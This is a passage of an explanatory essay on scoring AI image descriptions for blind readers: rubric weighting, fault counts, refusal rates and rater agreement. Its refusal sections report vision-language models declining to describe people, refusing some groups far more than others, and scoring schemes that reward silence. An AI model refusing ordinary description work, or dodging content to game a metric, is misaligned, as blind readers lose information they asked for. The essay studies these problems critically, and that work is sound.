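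*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a rubric's criteria and the judgments on them fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. Neither a special weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria gave consistent improvements, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how their scores are combined. That is probably right for rubrics in which scores on most criteria rise and fall together. Respectful wording is different because faults are rare and a description that contains one may be excellent otherwise, so the result depends entirely on the weight.

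### Gates and caps

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, uses both gates and caps. One gate requires that the project's existing tests be left untouched. Failing a "blocker", or must-pass criterion, caps the score, for example at 60% of full credit. On a five-point scale, a 60% cap would limit the demeaning description to 3.0.

Gates suit failures that make the rest of an answer worthless. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, a reply that recommends lilies to a cat owner scores zero, however good its other advice, because lilies are toxic to cats. *Hy-MultiTurn* avoids gates where failures come in degrees, because a gate gives one miss the same score as twenty. A gate on all disrespectful wording in image descriptions would fail both "bravely gives a talk" and a remark about someone's breasts. A developer who had eliminated the sexual remarks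 but not the patronizing compliments would see no improvement in the score.

The evaluator also has to decide what to do with a description that fails. If the evaluator leaves it out of the average, a system can produce insulting descriptions of 20 people in a set of 500 without lowering its score. Publishing the pass rate next to the average for all descriptions is better, and it also keeps rare faults from being hidden by dilution, as they are in THumB's totals.

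Harsh scoring has a side effect, though, which is to make silence safer. Suppose a system that mentions the wheelchair words it neutrally a share *q* of the time and otherwise produces the demeaning description, which scores *x*. On average it gets 5*q* + *x*(1 − *q*). A system that never mentions wheelchairs gets the vague description's score every time. Mentioning the wheelchair pays only if *q* is high enough:

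| Scheme | How often the wording must be neutral for mentioning to pay |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 | More than 0% |
| Weighted criterion, one fifth | More than 33% |
| Cap at 3 | More than 50% |
| Penalty of 2 | More than 60% |
| Gate, with a failure scored as 0 | More than 80% |

A developer whose model gets the wording right three times in four would get a higher published score under the gate by training the model not to mention wheelchairs, but blind readers would lose that information.

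To fix this, a rubric that is strict about wording needs to be about as strict about omitting relevant people and traits. If the vague description got 1 for recall instead of 3, its total would be 3.0, and mentioning the wheelchair would give a higher expected score whenever the chance of passing the gate was above 60%.

### A separate count of faults

Translation researchers have a well-developed method for counting faults, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used it to compare translation systems in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators highlighted each error in a sentence and gave it a type, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Each small punctuation error added 0.1 penalty points, other minor errors 1, and major errors 5. A sentence too garbled to mark up received 25 penalty points.

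Applied to the photograph, the method gives a record like this:

| Description | Fault | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | "Confined to" | Deficit wording | Major |
| Demeaning | "bravely" | Stereotype, and unsupported by the picture | Minor |
| Vague | Wheelchair missing | Relevant trait omitted | Major |

The error record lists the insult and the omission separately and shows a developer which phrase to fix. Because the record doesn't have to be subtracted from a score, a rater can list "bravely" under two error types without penalizing the description twice. Freitag and colleagues make a similar case for MQM. Once the errors are recorded, anyone can derive a score that suits their purpose, and can derive a different one later.

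Counting errors probably doesn't make the ranking more accurate, but it does show what went wrong. In English-to-German translation, professionals who rated each sentence from 0 to 6 ranked the ten sets of translations almost exactly as the MQM scores did. Crowdworkers using the same scale produced a noticeably different order.

Turning a count back into one number brings the old problems back. *LQM* (2026), a version of MQM for translation between languages and dialects, adds up the severity points and divides by the number of words:

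$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{severity points}}{\text{words}}\right)\right)$$

With per-word scoring, the demeaning description would score 25 out of 100, because it has eight words and 6 severity points. The same two phrases in a 100-word description would score 94. In image description the system chooses the length, so it could raise its score by adding harmless details around an insult. Counting faults per 100 descriptions of people avoids this. Per-word scoring may be fair for translation, where the length of the original determines the length of the translation.

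Severity points also vary between papers. LQM counts a critical error as 25 points and *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) counts one as 10, though both attribute their weights to MQM. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about where it began. If "confined to" were a critical fault in that 100-word description, the score would be 74 with the 25-point weight and 89 with the 10-point weight.

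Freitag and colleagues and the 2024 paper both tested their weights by resampling the data and checking whether the ranking of systems, or of translations, stayed the same. A stable ranking is useful, but stability doesn't measure how much an insult hurts. MQM as Freitag and colleagues used it also has a "neutral" level, with no penalty, for purely subjective opinions. Anyone who regards objections to "confined" as a matter of taste could rate them all neutral.

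### Refusing to describe

The surest way to avoid disrespectful wording is to write nothing about the person, and current models sometimes do that.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* tested 15 models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, on 200 realistic computer-generated images of people at work and in everyday activities. Each model described each person once from a plain prompt and nine more times from prompts adding that the person "may have" a disability, with one prompt for each of nine categories, such as mobility impairments or mental health disorders. Pairing each of these nine descriptions with the plain one gave 1,800 pairs per model. A language model compared the two descriptions in each pair, without the image, and checked the one from the disability prompt for four faults: unsupported inference about the person's abilities or feelings, stereotypes such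 as "inspiring", pitying language such as "suffers from", and abstention (a full or partial refusal to describe).

Unsupported inference was by far the most common fault in the wording. In one of the paper's examples, a model said that a man holding a cup of coffee had a speech impediment, "as evidenced by his slurred speech", although a still picture can't show how someone speaks. In another, a model suggested that a woman might have obsessive-compulsive disorder because she was sweeping.

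The table gives the percentages for five of the models. The last two columns are simple averages, added here to show the effect of counting refusals.

| Model | Inference | Stereotype | Pity | Abstention | Average of the three wording faults | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.67 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Phi-4 | 12.72 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 7.89 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
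| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.06 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Aya Vision | 75.28 | 10.28 | 13.83 | 12.28 | 33.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.28 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.22 | 31.9 | 24.0 |

(A few abstention figures elsewhere in the paper are below zero, so the column probably shows how much more often a model refused after the disability prompt than after the plain one.)

On wording alone, GPT-4o is the best of the 15 models. If a refusal counts as much as the other faults, GPT-4o drops to seventh and Phi-4 comes first. Refusals alone don't explain GPT-4o's good wording, because even if all its unsupported inferences fell among the roughly 58% of cases it described, the rate there would be under 5%. But readers would have gone without a description in about four cases out of ten.

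Abstaining may have been the right response, though, because the images didn't show the suggested condition, and under the rules in the last section a describer leaves out a disability that is neither visible nor confirmed. Refusals were concentrated in conditions that a picture often can't show, such as learning disorders (15.9%) and mental health disorders (19.0%), and were rare for mobility impairments (2.8%). But the best response was to describe the person and ignore the suggestion. A blind mother might mention that her son has epilepsy when she only wants to know whether he is smiling in a photograph, and refusing to tell her doesn't protect him.

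A model can keep both unsupported inferences and abstentions low. When the researchers added an instruction to be factual and neutral and to avoid assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsupported inferences fell from 40.9% to 1.3% and its abstentions from 2.1% to zero. GPT-4o still abstained in 40.9% of cases. GPT-4o mini's inferences appear to have fallen from 45.1% to zero while its abstentions rose from 22.3% to 40.9%, but this result is doubtful. Two other measures in its row match GPT-4o's to two decimal places, which suggests that somebody copied figures from one row to the other.

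The audit has other weaknesses. Its judge treated the first description of each image as correct, so any mistake in it became part of the standard. According to the paper's abstract, annotators with lived experience of disability validated the judge, but the appendix describes one of the two annotators as having worked with accessibility technologies and the other as a sighted language-technology specialist. They checked 120 responses, all about vision impairment. The images also contained no visible signs of disability such as wheelchairs or hearing aids, so the audit doesn't show how models describe people like the speaker in the photograph.

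The audit at least measured refusals, which other bias tests discard or count as unbiased. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to guess people's income, education, politics and religion from photographs, and classified a refusal as unbiased. That is defensible for such questions, since nobody should guess a stranger's religion from a photograph, but it would be a mistake in an evaluation of descriptions, where the reader has asked for something reasonable.

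Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested what happens when refusals go through ordinary bias-scoring tools. The study used text alone and three small models, only one of which, Llama 3.1 8B, refused anything. Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 otherwise similar prompts about Americans. One of the seven scoring tools, a list of biased words, rated the models' answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as their answers about Americans when refusals were excluded. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, making the models look fairer to North Koreans, because Llama refused more prompts about them and a polite refusal contains no biased words.

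With another word list, HurtLex, the ratio appeared to improve from 0.79 to 1.18 because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. After the researchers removed "can", the ratio was 0.77.

Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice, and they don't claim that large current models behave like Llama. Their recommendation to publish each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the answers applies regardless of the cause.

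### Faults that show only across many descriptions

A rater who reads one refusal cannot tell whether the system refuses some groups more than others. Several studies have found such differences in models that interpret images.

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, asked GPT-4V to classify the people in 630 single-face pictures from YouTube and TikTok as female or male. The prompts began with the race and gender of the person asking, such as "I identify as Asian, and I am a woman". When that person was transgender or non-binary, GPT-4V refused between 18% and 56% of the time, depending on the stated race, and most often for a white transgender person. It refused far less often when the person asking was a man or a woman.

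A model that never guessed gender from a face would follow a cautious version of the rules in the last section. GPT-4V, however, declined mainly when certain people asked, even though the pictures were the same. The study tested forced classification by a 2023 model, so it doesn't show that a transgender person using a description app today would get fewer answers. An evaluator could test that by varying the personal details a user gives the app.

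Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the person shown. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models the same neutral questions about images of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about images of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. Across models and groups, refusal rates ranged from 0 to 65%. The images were computer-generated, with only ten per group, but a difference between groups persisted with real photographs.

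Some researchers avoid refusals by not asking the model to describe the person in the picture. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) supplies a picture of a person as information about the user and then asks for a story or an explanation of a term. No model refused, whereas earlier benchmarks had many refusals. The method can reveal whether a model treats users differently, but it can't replace a test of how models describe the person in a picture.

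Another fault of this kind is that a system may mention race for some groups and not for others. Huang and colleagues collected 700 photographs of people from five racial groups and seven occupations, and had each model write 16 descriptions of every photograph, or 11,200 per model. They looked for "marked words", which are significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in those of a reference group. Words such as "Asian" and "Black" were prominent in descriptions of the people they refer to, while "white" was far rarer in descriptions of white people. "Muslim" appeared only for Middle Eastern people. "Nurse" was typical for women and "doctor" for men, even though the set contained equal numbers of each.

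Some words on the lists may simply describe the photographs accurately. Huang and colleagues found the photographs by searching Google Images, and the search results probably differed between groups in more than race. "Pasta" and "wig" are on the lists for white people, most likely because some of the cooks were holding pasta and some of the lawyers were British barristers. GPT-4o's ten most distinctive words for each group included no racial label, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's included "African American", "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" but not "white".

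Marked words show which labels are lopsided but not how often a system uses them. For that, an evaluator needs mention rates. Suppose three systems each describe 100 photographs of Black people and 100 of white people, matched for setting and purpose. The figures are invented:

| System | Names race for Black people | Names race for white people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 6 | 54 points |
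| Y | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System X might write "A Black doctor reads a chart" for one photograph and "A doctor reads a chart" for a matched photograph of a white doctor. If the label is confirmed, both descriptions are true, and a rater who sees them separately might well pass both. Together they treat white as the default, and an evaluator can count how often such pairs occur. Edwards's participant made the same complaint about books that mention skin color only for characters of color.

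The uncertainty in a gap between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ photographs, is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For system X this gives 54 points, plus or minus 11, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance. A system that named race for 30 Black people and 20 white people would have a gap of 10 points, plus or minus 12, which could be due to chance. Detecting a 10-point gap takes several hundred photographs per group.

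The mention rate depends on whether refusals are counted. If a system refuses to describe 40 of the 100 Black people and mentions race for 36 of the other 60, it mentions race for 36% of the photographs but in 60% of its descriptions. The evaluator should publish both figures, along with the refusal rate.

A gap of zero isn't enough either. Systems Y and Z treat the two groups alike, but Y may mention race on pages where it is irrelevant, and Z may omit it in an article about discrimination. To find out, the evaluator has to use the notes on relevance from the last section to calculate the rates separately for photographs where race matters and photographs where it doesn't.

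The disability audit's results are similarly hard to interpret. After the disability prompts, models speculated most about white men and least about Black women, whose descriptions stayed closest to what was visible. If fewer inferences are better, the models treated Black women best. But these descriptions may also have left more out, and the paper doesn't report whether they did.

### The values inside the number

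Someone has to decide what counts as respectful, and the choice is easy to miss once it has become a score.

The disability audit is unusually open about its sources. Its five principles draw on the UN convention on disability rights, a journalists' style guide, accessibility standards, and advice from disabled people and professionals. It also credits WCAG 2.2 with a caution against speculation, although WCAG's rule on images doesn't cover how to describe people. The audit scores only three of the principles, those on inference, stereotypes and pity. It doesn't score whether the disability was worth mentioning, because its own prompts mentioned it, and it doesn't enforce preferences about terms, because they vary between communities. Leaving terms out is sensible, but it means that a model could use a word that a particular community hates and still get a perfect score.

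Norms also vary by place. Huang and colleagues point out that their five racial groups follow American categories and leave out Indigenous and multiracial people. An evaluator who used the same groups in Brazil or India would measure whether the descriptions fit American ideas about race.

Weights also contain choices, which are harder to spot than those in a list of banned phrases. In the photograph example, a penalty of 0.5 implies that "confined to a wheelchair" is as bad as one lost point of recall. Nobody has to defend that comparison because it is never written out. A simple safeguard is to state it in a sentence, such as "Two missing details are as bad as one demeaning phrase." The weight is wrong if the people running the evaluation would be embarrassed to publish that sentence.

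Acceptable terms also change over time. US federal law used "mental retardation" as a neutral term until 2010, when Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in health, education and labor statutes. Under a 2005 rubric that followed the law, raters would have accepted a term that many would now treat as a severe fault. Usage also changes unevenly. The audit penalizes "confined to", but its own survey of earlier research uses "wheelchair-bound" when describing a stereotype. If evaluators keep the descriptions and marked phrases as well as the total scores, later raters can apply new rules to old results. Each set of rules needs a date, and scores made under different versions shouldn't go into one ranking.

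Averaging scores hides disagreement about values. Suppose two groups of four raters judge the phrase "bravely gives a talk". In the first group, all four find it mildly annoying and deduct 0.5. In the second, three see nothing wrong and the fourth, who uses a wheelchair, deducts 2. The average penalty is 0.5 in both groups, but the first result suggests a small fault that everyone notices, and the second suggests a serious one that most people overlook.

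The same thing can happen in published research. Huang and colleagues also asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how biased certain inferences were, such as a guess at an athlete's religion. Three people rated each inference, and the researchers counted it as biased if the average was at least 3. If one person gave it 5, for severe bias, and two gave it 1, the average would be 2.33 and the inference would count as reasonable. Averaging like this is least suitable when the outvoted raters belong to the group the inference is about.

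### Leaving the criterion out

Many evaluators have scored only accuracy and coverage and left respect to someone else. *EXPERT* (2025), for example, is a caption metric that explains its scores in terms of fluency, relevance and descriptiveness.

An evaluator who includes no criterion for respect has in effect given it a weight of zero. The demeaning description of the speaker then scores 4.5 and the vague one 4.0, so a developer who picks models by that score will tend to get more detailed descriptions, including demeaning ones. Someone could argue for a weight of zero, but it is as much a judgment about values as any other weight.

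A bad score for respect can do more harm than no score, because a careful reader who sees no score at least knows that nobody has checked. A company can cite a column of zeros as evidence that its descriptions are safe, even when averaging and rounding have hidden a few insults or the system has refused to describe half the people. Developers also train their systems to do well on whatever scores evaluators publish. If a system can improve its score by not describing people, blind readers will get fewer descriptions of people, and the company can call the change an improvement in fairness.

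That is a strong argument against using a poorly tested number or folding respect into a single total, but a weaker one against measuring respect at all. An evaluator can publish the count of faults, the phrases themselves and the refusal rate separately. Readers can then dispute a particular judgment, such as whether "bravely" belongs on the list, without having to accept or reject the whole score.

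An evaluator can also test whether a score is reliable before publishing it. One way is to make altered copies of a few dozen acceptable descriptions of people and score both sets. Some copies would include phrases such as "confined to a wheelchair", others would omit a relevant trait, and others would be replaced entirely with a polite refusal. A useful measure gives worse scores for each kind of damage, and for the right reason. Kashif and colleagues ran a similar test by putting the refusals back into their data, and none of their seven tools detected that the two groups were refused at different rates.

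## Choosing raters and checking their agreement

A rubric's results depend on who applies it. Suppose a system writes "A person in a wheelchair gives a talk" for the photograph in the last section, but the speaker is sitting in an office chair. A blind rater can judge whether the sentence suits an article on public transport, whether it is easy to follow by ear and whether the wording is respectful, but can't notice the mistake. A sighted rater notices it at once but can only guess how useful the sentence is to someone who can't see the picture.

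### Who can judge what

A sensible division of labor gives each question to the people who can answer it.

| Question | Who should answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is every statement true of the image? | Sighted raters, or subject experts for charts and diagrams | The image |
| Does the text serve the reader's purpose? | BLV raters | The page or task, without the image |
| Is it the right length, and easy to follow by ear? | BLV raters | A screen reader, set to the speed they normally use |
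| Does it leave out anything important? | BLV raters decide what is important, and sighted raters check whether the image shows it | A shared list of the important content |
| Is the wording respectful? | People from the group described, blind or sighted | The text, and anything the person shown has said about their own identity |

Blind raters catch some errors, such as the absurd expiration date on the bag of salad, but only when the text conflicts with something they already know. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, recruited 15 blind and low-vision people who used AI tools for descriptions. The participants rated the tools' reliability at 4.56 out of 7 on average, and several stressed the need to check facts when the stakes were high. Giving blind raters another AI tool to check with is risky because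 it may make the same mistake as the system under test.

The evaluation also has to combine the answers of blind and sighted raters. "Box of tablets, 200 mg" sounds ideal to a blind rater even if the box is labelled 100 mg. One solution is to have blind raters score the text first, as ordinary readers. The evaluators then tell them which errors the sighted raters found and ask how much harm each could do, because sighted raters are badly placed to judge that.

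Some professional audio describers already work in a similar way. For *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a collection of audio descriptions for 433 YouTube videos with two teams, each pairing a sighted writer with a blind one. The sighted writer drafted the descriptions and fitted them into the pauses in the soundtrack. The blind writer then listened to the whole video and checked that it made sense without the picture before approving it.

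When sighted raters work alone, it is safer to ask them only for comparisons they can make. In *PoSh* (2025), a project on scoring detailed descriptions, graders see the image, a description marked as correct and two machine-written ones. They compare the two machine-written descriptions on mistakes, on details they leave out that the correct description includes, and on which could better replace it. Graders don't have to imagine a blind reader, but whoever wrote the correct description has already decided what that reader needs.

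### Blind and sighted raters on the same descriptions

To test how well sighted people guess what is useful, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, had sighted people and blind or low-vision people rate the same descriptions. They paired each of 18 images with the opening paragraphs of three different Wikipedia articles. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote descriptions for people who couldn't see the images, without guidance on what to include. After exclusions there were 272 descriptions, averaging 25 words.

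Raters read the article and the description, then answered five questions on five-point scales:

| Question | What it asked |
|---|---|
| Overall | How good is the description? |
| Imaginability | How well does it help you imagine the image? |
| Relevance | How well does it capture the relevant information? |
| Irrelevance | How much irrelevant information does it add? |
| Fit | How well does the image fit the article? |

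(The researchers turned the irrelevance scale round, so that a high score is good on all five.)

Fifty-nine sighted raters answered these questions without the image, then saw it and could change any answer except the one about imaginability. Sixteen BLV raters scored the 68 descriptions that had the most sighted ratings. Each scored 17, so every description got four BLV ratings. They also answered five open-ended questions about each description.

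The two groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.5 for overall quality, imaginability and irrelevance, and above 0.6 for relevance. (These figures come from a chart's text description in an accessible web version of Kreiss and colleagues' paper.) Showing sighted raters the image made little difference, except on the question of fit. Kreiss and colleagues find the correlations encouraging, and they do show that sighted raters' guesses are better than nothing. But a correlation of 0.5 means that one group's averages account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Some of the gap is noise, because an average of four ratings is imprecise, and the paper doesn't separate this noise from real differences between the groups.

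To test whether context matters, Kreiss and colleagues modelled each overall rating as

$$\text{overall} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{imaginability} + \beta_2\,\text{relevance} + \beta_3\,\text{irrelevance} + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{description}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *u* allows for some raters being more generous than others, *v* allows for some descriptions being better than others for reasons the questions don't cover, and ε is the remaining variation. In the BLV ratings, relevance to the article counted about as much as imaginability in predicting the overall rating, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42 respectively. If context didn't matter, imaginability alone should have been enough. The sighted ratings showed the same pattern.

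This evidence is somewhat indirect. Kreiss and colleagues give the example of a gazebo description that would suit the article on gazebos and be useless in the one on sculpture, even though the photograph shows both. But raters saw each description only with the article it was written for, so nobody rated the same description in two articles. Each rater also gave both the relevance and overall ratings, and someone who likes a description may rate it higher on everything. An evaluator could get a more direct measure by pairing a few dozen descriptions with different articles and having new raters score them.

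BLV raters tended to give longer descriptions higher overall scores, with length alone explaining about 15% of the variation, while sighted raters did not. Both groups thought longer texts contained more irrelevant information, but this bothered the BLV raters less. Kreiss and colleagues point out that popular guidelines recommend short descriptions. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, report a similar mismatch between guidelines and preferences for audio descriptions of university lectures. Descriptions that complied with their 45-rule standard, compiled largely from professional guidance, didn't necessarily match BLV raters' preferences, most notably on length.

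The result is consistent with the complaints about Be My AI's long replies. The longest text in the Wikipedia study had 541 characters, or roughly 90 words, while Be My AI users in the Maryland study received a median of 160 words per conversation. Wikipedia readers also can't ask an app follow-up questions, so a second sentence is more useful to them.

Kreiss and colleagues chose five-point scales partly because forms that work well with screen readers, such as Google Forms, support them better than other ways of rating. They tested the study's accessibility before sending it out. A known problem with five-point scales is that one person's step from 3 to 4 may be bigger than another's, which the researchers tried to limit by collecting many ratings from each person and including *u* in the model. Choosing between two descriptions avoids this problem, and Psychias and Gao built an audio interface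 for these comparisons. Raters heard the lecture context and two descriptions in the same synthetic voice, chose one or called them equal, and gave a short reason.

Only the sighted raters in the Wikipedia study had to indicate whether each description contained false statements or discriminatory language. Blind raters could have judged whether the language was discriminatory, though not whether the statements were false. The paper doesn't report the sighted raters' answers.

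### Rewriting "fear" for sighted raters

BLV raters are hard to recruit in large numbers, so researchers sometimes design the criteria with a few of them and have sighted people do most of the scoring. Kim, An and colleagues did this for walking directions in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025). They collected 1,152 photographs, mostly of streets, and had a language model write requests a blind pedestrian might make, such as how to enter a particular shop. Vision-language models then wrote the directions.

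In the first round, six blind and low-vision participants scored directions in face-to-face interviews for fear, actionability (whether they could carry out the steps), sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The directions did well on fear and actionability, but participants wanted a short overview followed by specific steps, with distances in meters or paces instead of generic warnings to watch out for cars. In a second round, four participants, two of them new, worked online with screen readers. They strongly preferred directions in the new format and directions that a person had edited, even without knowing which had been edited. They still disagreed about how much detail to include.

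Kim and colleagues then hired 25 sighted annotators. They reasoned that sighted people can't authentically judge how a blind person feels, so they replaced the subjective criteria with ones that an annotator could check against the photograph:

| BLV participants scored | Sighted annotators scored |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety, and absence of hallucination (invented, irrelevant, repeated or badly ordered content) |
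| Actionability | Accuracy of directions, and accuracy of distances |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

Most of these seven criteria were rated from 1 to 5, while hallucination was rated yes or no. Two or three annotators scored each of 2,112 sets of directions, and their scores were used to test an automatic evaluator. The evaluator was trained on separate examples scored by GPT-4o mini.

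The main gain was that far more texts could be scored than six people could have managed in interviews, and no one had to test a bad description in traffic. The rules are also more concrete. A text with one wrong direction gets 4 for direction accuracy, and a text with two gets 3. A safety score of 3 is for steps that are safe but that a blind person can't perform, such as "observe". The new criteria also cover a danger that the fear score doesn't. A blind listener would find "The path ahead is clear" reassuring and give it a good score for fear even if a motorcycle were blocking the pavement, but a sighted annotator would mark it as unsafe.

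After the change, the seven scores no longer included a measure of fear. "There is a two-meter drop one step to your left" could be accurate, safe and terrifying. Kim and colleagues justified the change partly on the grounds that the models' directions already reduced fear. But that finding came from six people, five of them men and all aged 48 to 55, who judged the directions in an interview, not on a street. A frightened reader may stop using the app, and the scores would not show why.

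The researchers also didn't apply their reasoning to sufficiency, which they passed on unchanged. A sighted person has to guess whether directions contain everything a blind walker needs, and the BLV participants had disagreed about it. This matters for the results because sufficiency had the strongest correlation with the sighted annotators' overall ratings, at 0.85. Hallucination had the weakest, at 0.35, though the researchers think its yes-or-no scale is partly responsible.

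The direction scale is also too lenient. A text with one spatial error still gets 4 out of 5, although Kim and colleagues warn that a single such error poses a critical risk to a blind walker. A pass/fail gate would suit this criterion better.

The instructions also show signs of sighted guesswork. Before the scoring, 24 sighted annotators filtered the invented requests and had to reject any that relied on color or sound, because such cues are "difficult for a BLV person to perceive". But sound is one of a blind pedestrian's main guides, and one of the study's participants listed audible traffic signals as his main navigation aid. Participants did check the quality of the requests later, but a blind colleague reading the instructions would probably have caught the mistake about sound in minutes.

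The BLV participants and the sighted annotators scored different sets of directions. It would be useful for both groups to score the same hundred or so, as in the Wikipedia study, to find out which of the rewritten criteria still track BLV people's judgments.

### Raters who know the subject

Checking a description of a chart takes knowledge of the subject as well as the ability to see the chart. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, 12 staff members from university disability offices wrote alt text for figures from human–computer interaction research, once on their own and once with ChatGPT. They knew a lot about accessibility but little about the field. One said that even with AI they couldn't write from a knowledgeable perspective.

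Eleven experts in the field then judged 24 of the texts, two for each of 12 figures. They scored accuracy, completeness, clarity, effectiveness and descriptiveness, and the AI-assisted texts did significantly better on all five. The experts also found errors that the staff had let through. One noticed that a text put all the devices in a classroom diagram at the center of the tables when some were at the ends.

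These experts are good judges of accuracy and completeness, but effectiveness should be judged by readers who rely on alt text. The researchers recruited the experts for their knowledge of the field and of alt text, not because they relied on it themselves. In the writing study, AI-assisted texts averaged 141 words and unassisted ones 104. Experts who can see the figure may welcome the extra detail, but a student listening to the text before an exam may not.

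Before the expert evaluation began, two of the researchers independently scored 72 texts on the eight-criterion rubric. Their kappa was 0.72 for texts that people had written alone and 0.87 for AI-assisted texts. The raters and the rubric were the same, so the difference must come from the texts. Perhaps the AI-assisted texts were easier to score because ChatGPT gave them a more uniform structure. A kappa measured on one kind of description may therefore not hold for another.

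### Measuring the raters

*Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) measured together how good raters are and how hard each description is to rate. The study used ten YouTube videos, each with one audio description by a volunteer and two by AI models. Three sighted accessibility experts scored all 30 descriptions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including accuracy, consistency and timing. The middle of the three experts' scores became the reference.

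Then 25 other people and 19 vision-language models did the same task. Four of the people had worked in accessibility. The other 21 were graduate students with no accessibility experience, who received a short training session. Each rating scored 2 points if it matched the reference, 1 if it was one step away, and 0 if it was further off.

Do and colleagues analyzed these points with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats raters as students and descriptions as exam questions. Each rater has an ability θ, and each description has two difficulty steps, $\delta_1$ for getting from 0 points to 1 and $\delta_2$ for getting from 1 to 2. In the version they used, the partial credit model, the chances of earning 0, 1 and 2 points are in the ratio

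$$1 \;:\; e^{\theta-\delta_1} \;:\; e^{(\theta-\delta_1)+(\theta-\delta_2)}$$

If the step difficulties are −1 and 1, a rater with an ability of 0 matches the reference 21% of the time and misses by two or more scale points another 21% of the time. For a rater with an ability of 1, these figures are 47% and 6%. Unlike a plain average, the model adjusts for the difficulty of the descriptions, so raters don't get higher ability estimates just because they were given easy ones.

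People and models scored similarly, with people slightly ahead on most criteria. Both groups found the two delivery criteria harder than most of the content criteria. Accuracy and consistency separated good raters from poor ones most clearly. "Equal", which covers whether a description preserves the video's meaning without distortion or bias, did so least clearly. It is also the closest of the six criteria to a value judgment. The weaker separation may be because "Equal" leaves more to interpretation. If so, a low score may only mean that the rater's interpretation differs from that of the three experts.

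The model also shows how predictable each rater is. A fit statistic near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much as the model expects, and Do and colleagues accepted values from 0.75 to 1.33. One person's fit statistics were 1.85 on accuracy and 2.56 on "Equal". A misfit on "Equal" alone might have reflected an unusual opinion, but a misfit on accuracy as well suggests carelessness or a misreading of the instructions. Several AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were erratic on more than one criterion.

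A model's general ability with video was a poor predictor of how well it rated. Of the seven models with a published score on a video-understanding benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored lowest but was the best rater, and the two highest scorers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, ranked near the bottom as raters. Seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

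Do and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can match the reference without being a good rater. Someone who gives every description a 3 earns at least one point whenever the reference is 2, 3 or 4. Written comments revealed more about the raters. One person marked down the timing of a *Star Wars* trailer's narration because it "describes her stance slightly too early before the TIE fighter approaches". The model Phi-4 gave a 4 for accuracy partly because some details were missing, but didn't name any. Asking raters for a reason and a specific phrase or moment therefore helps to check their work and shows developers what to fix.

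The study didn't measure how well raters judge respectful wording. The professional guidelines it drew on include a criterion called "Appropriate", on avoiding offensive content, but Do and colleagues left it out because they regard it as pass-or-fail and unsuited to a graded scale. They suggest applying it as a gate before scoring. Item response theory can handle a pass-or-fail criterion, since its simplest models are for right-or-wrong answers. But all 30 descriptions passed, so there was no offensive wording for raters to detect. To find out which raters can spot disrespectful wording, an evaluator has to include descriptions that contain it.

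### When raters disagree

Low agreement about whether descriptions are respectful is harder to interpret than low agreement about their accuracy, which usually means that somebody has made a mistake. The right response to disagreement about respect depends on its cause.

| Cause | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Raters are unsure, and their reasons show that they read the rule differently | Rewrite the rule, add examples and test it on new descriptions |
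| Careless rater | One person differs from the rest even on questions with a known answer | Retrain or exclude that person, by a test fixed in advance |
| Real difference of opinion | Raters are sure, give good reasons and repeat their own verdicts | Keep every verdict and publish the split |

Asking raters how confident they are is an easy first step in checking their agreement. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) had three people choose the image with the more negative mood in each of 63 pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. If raters agree but aren't confident, the difference is probably subtle. If they disagree and are all confident, they probably see the images in fundamentally different ways.

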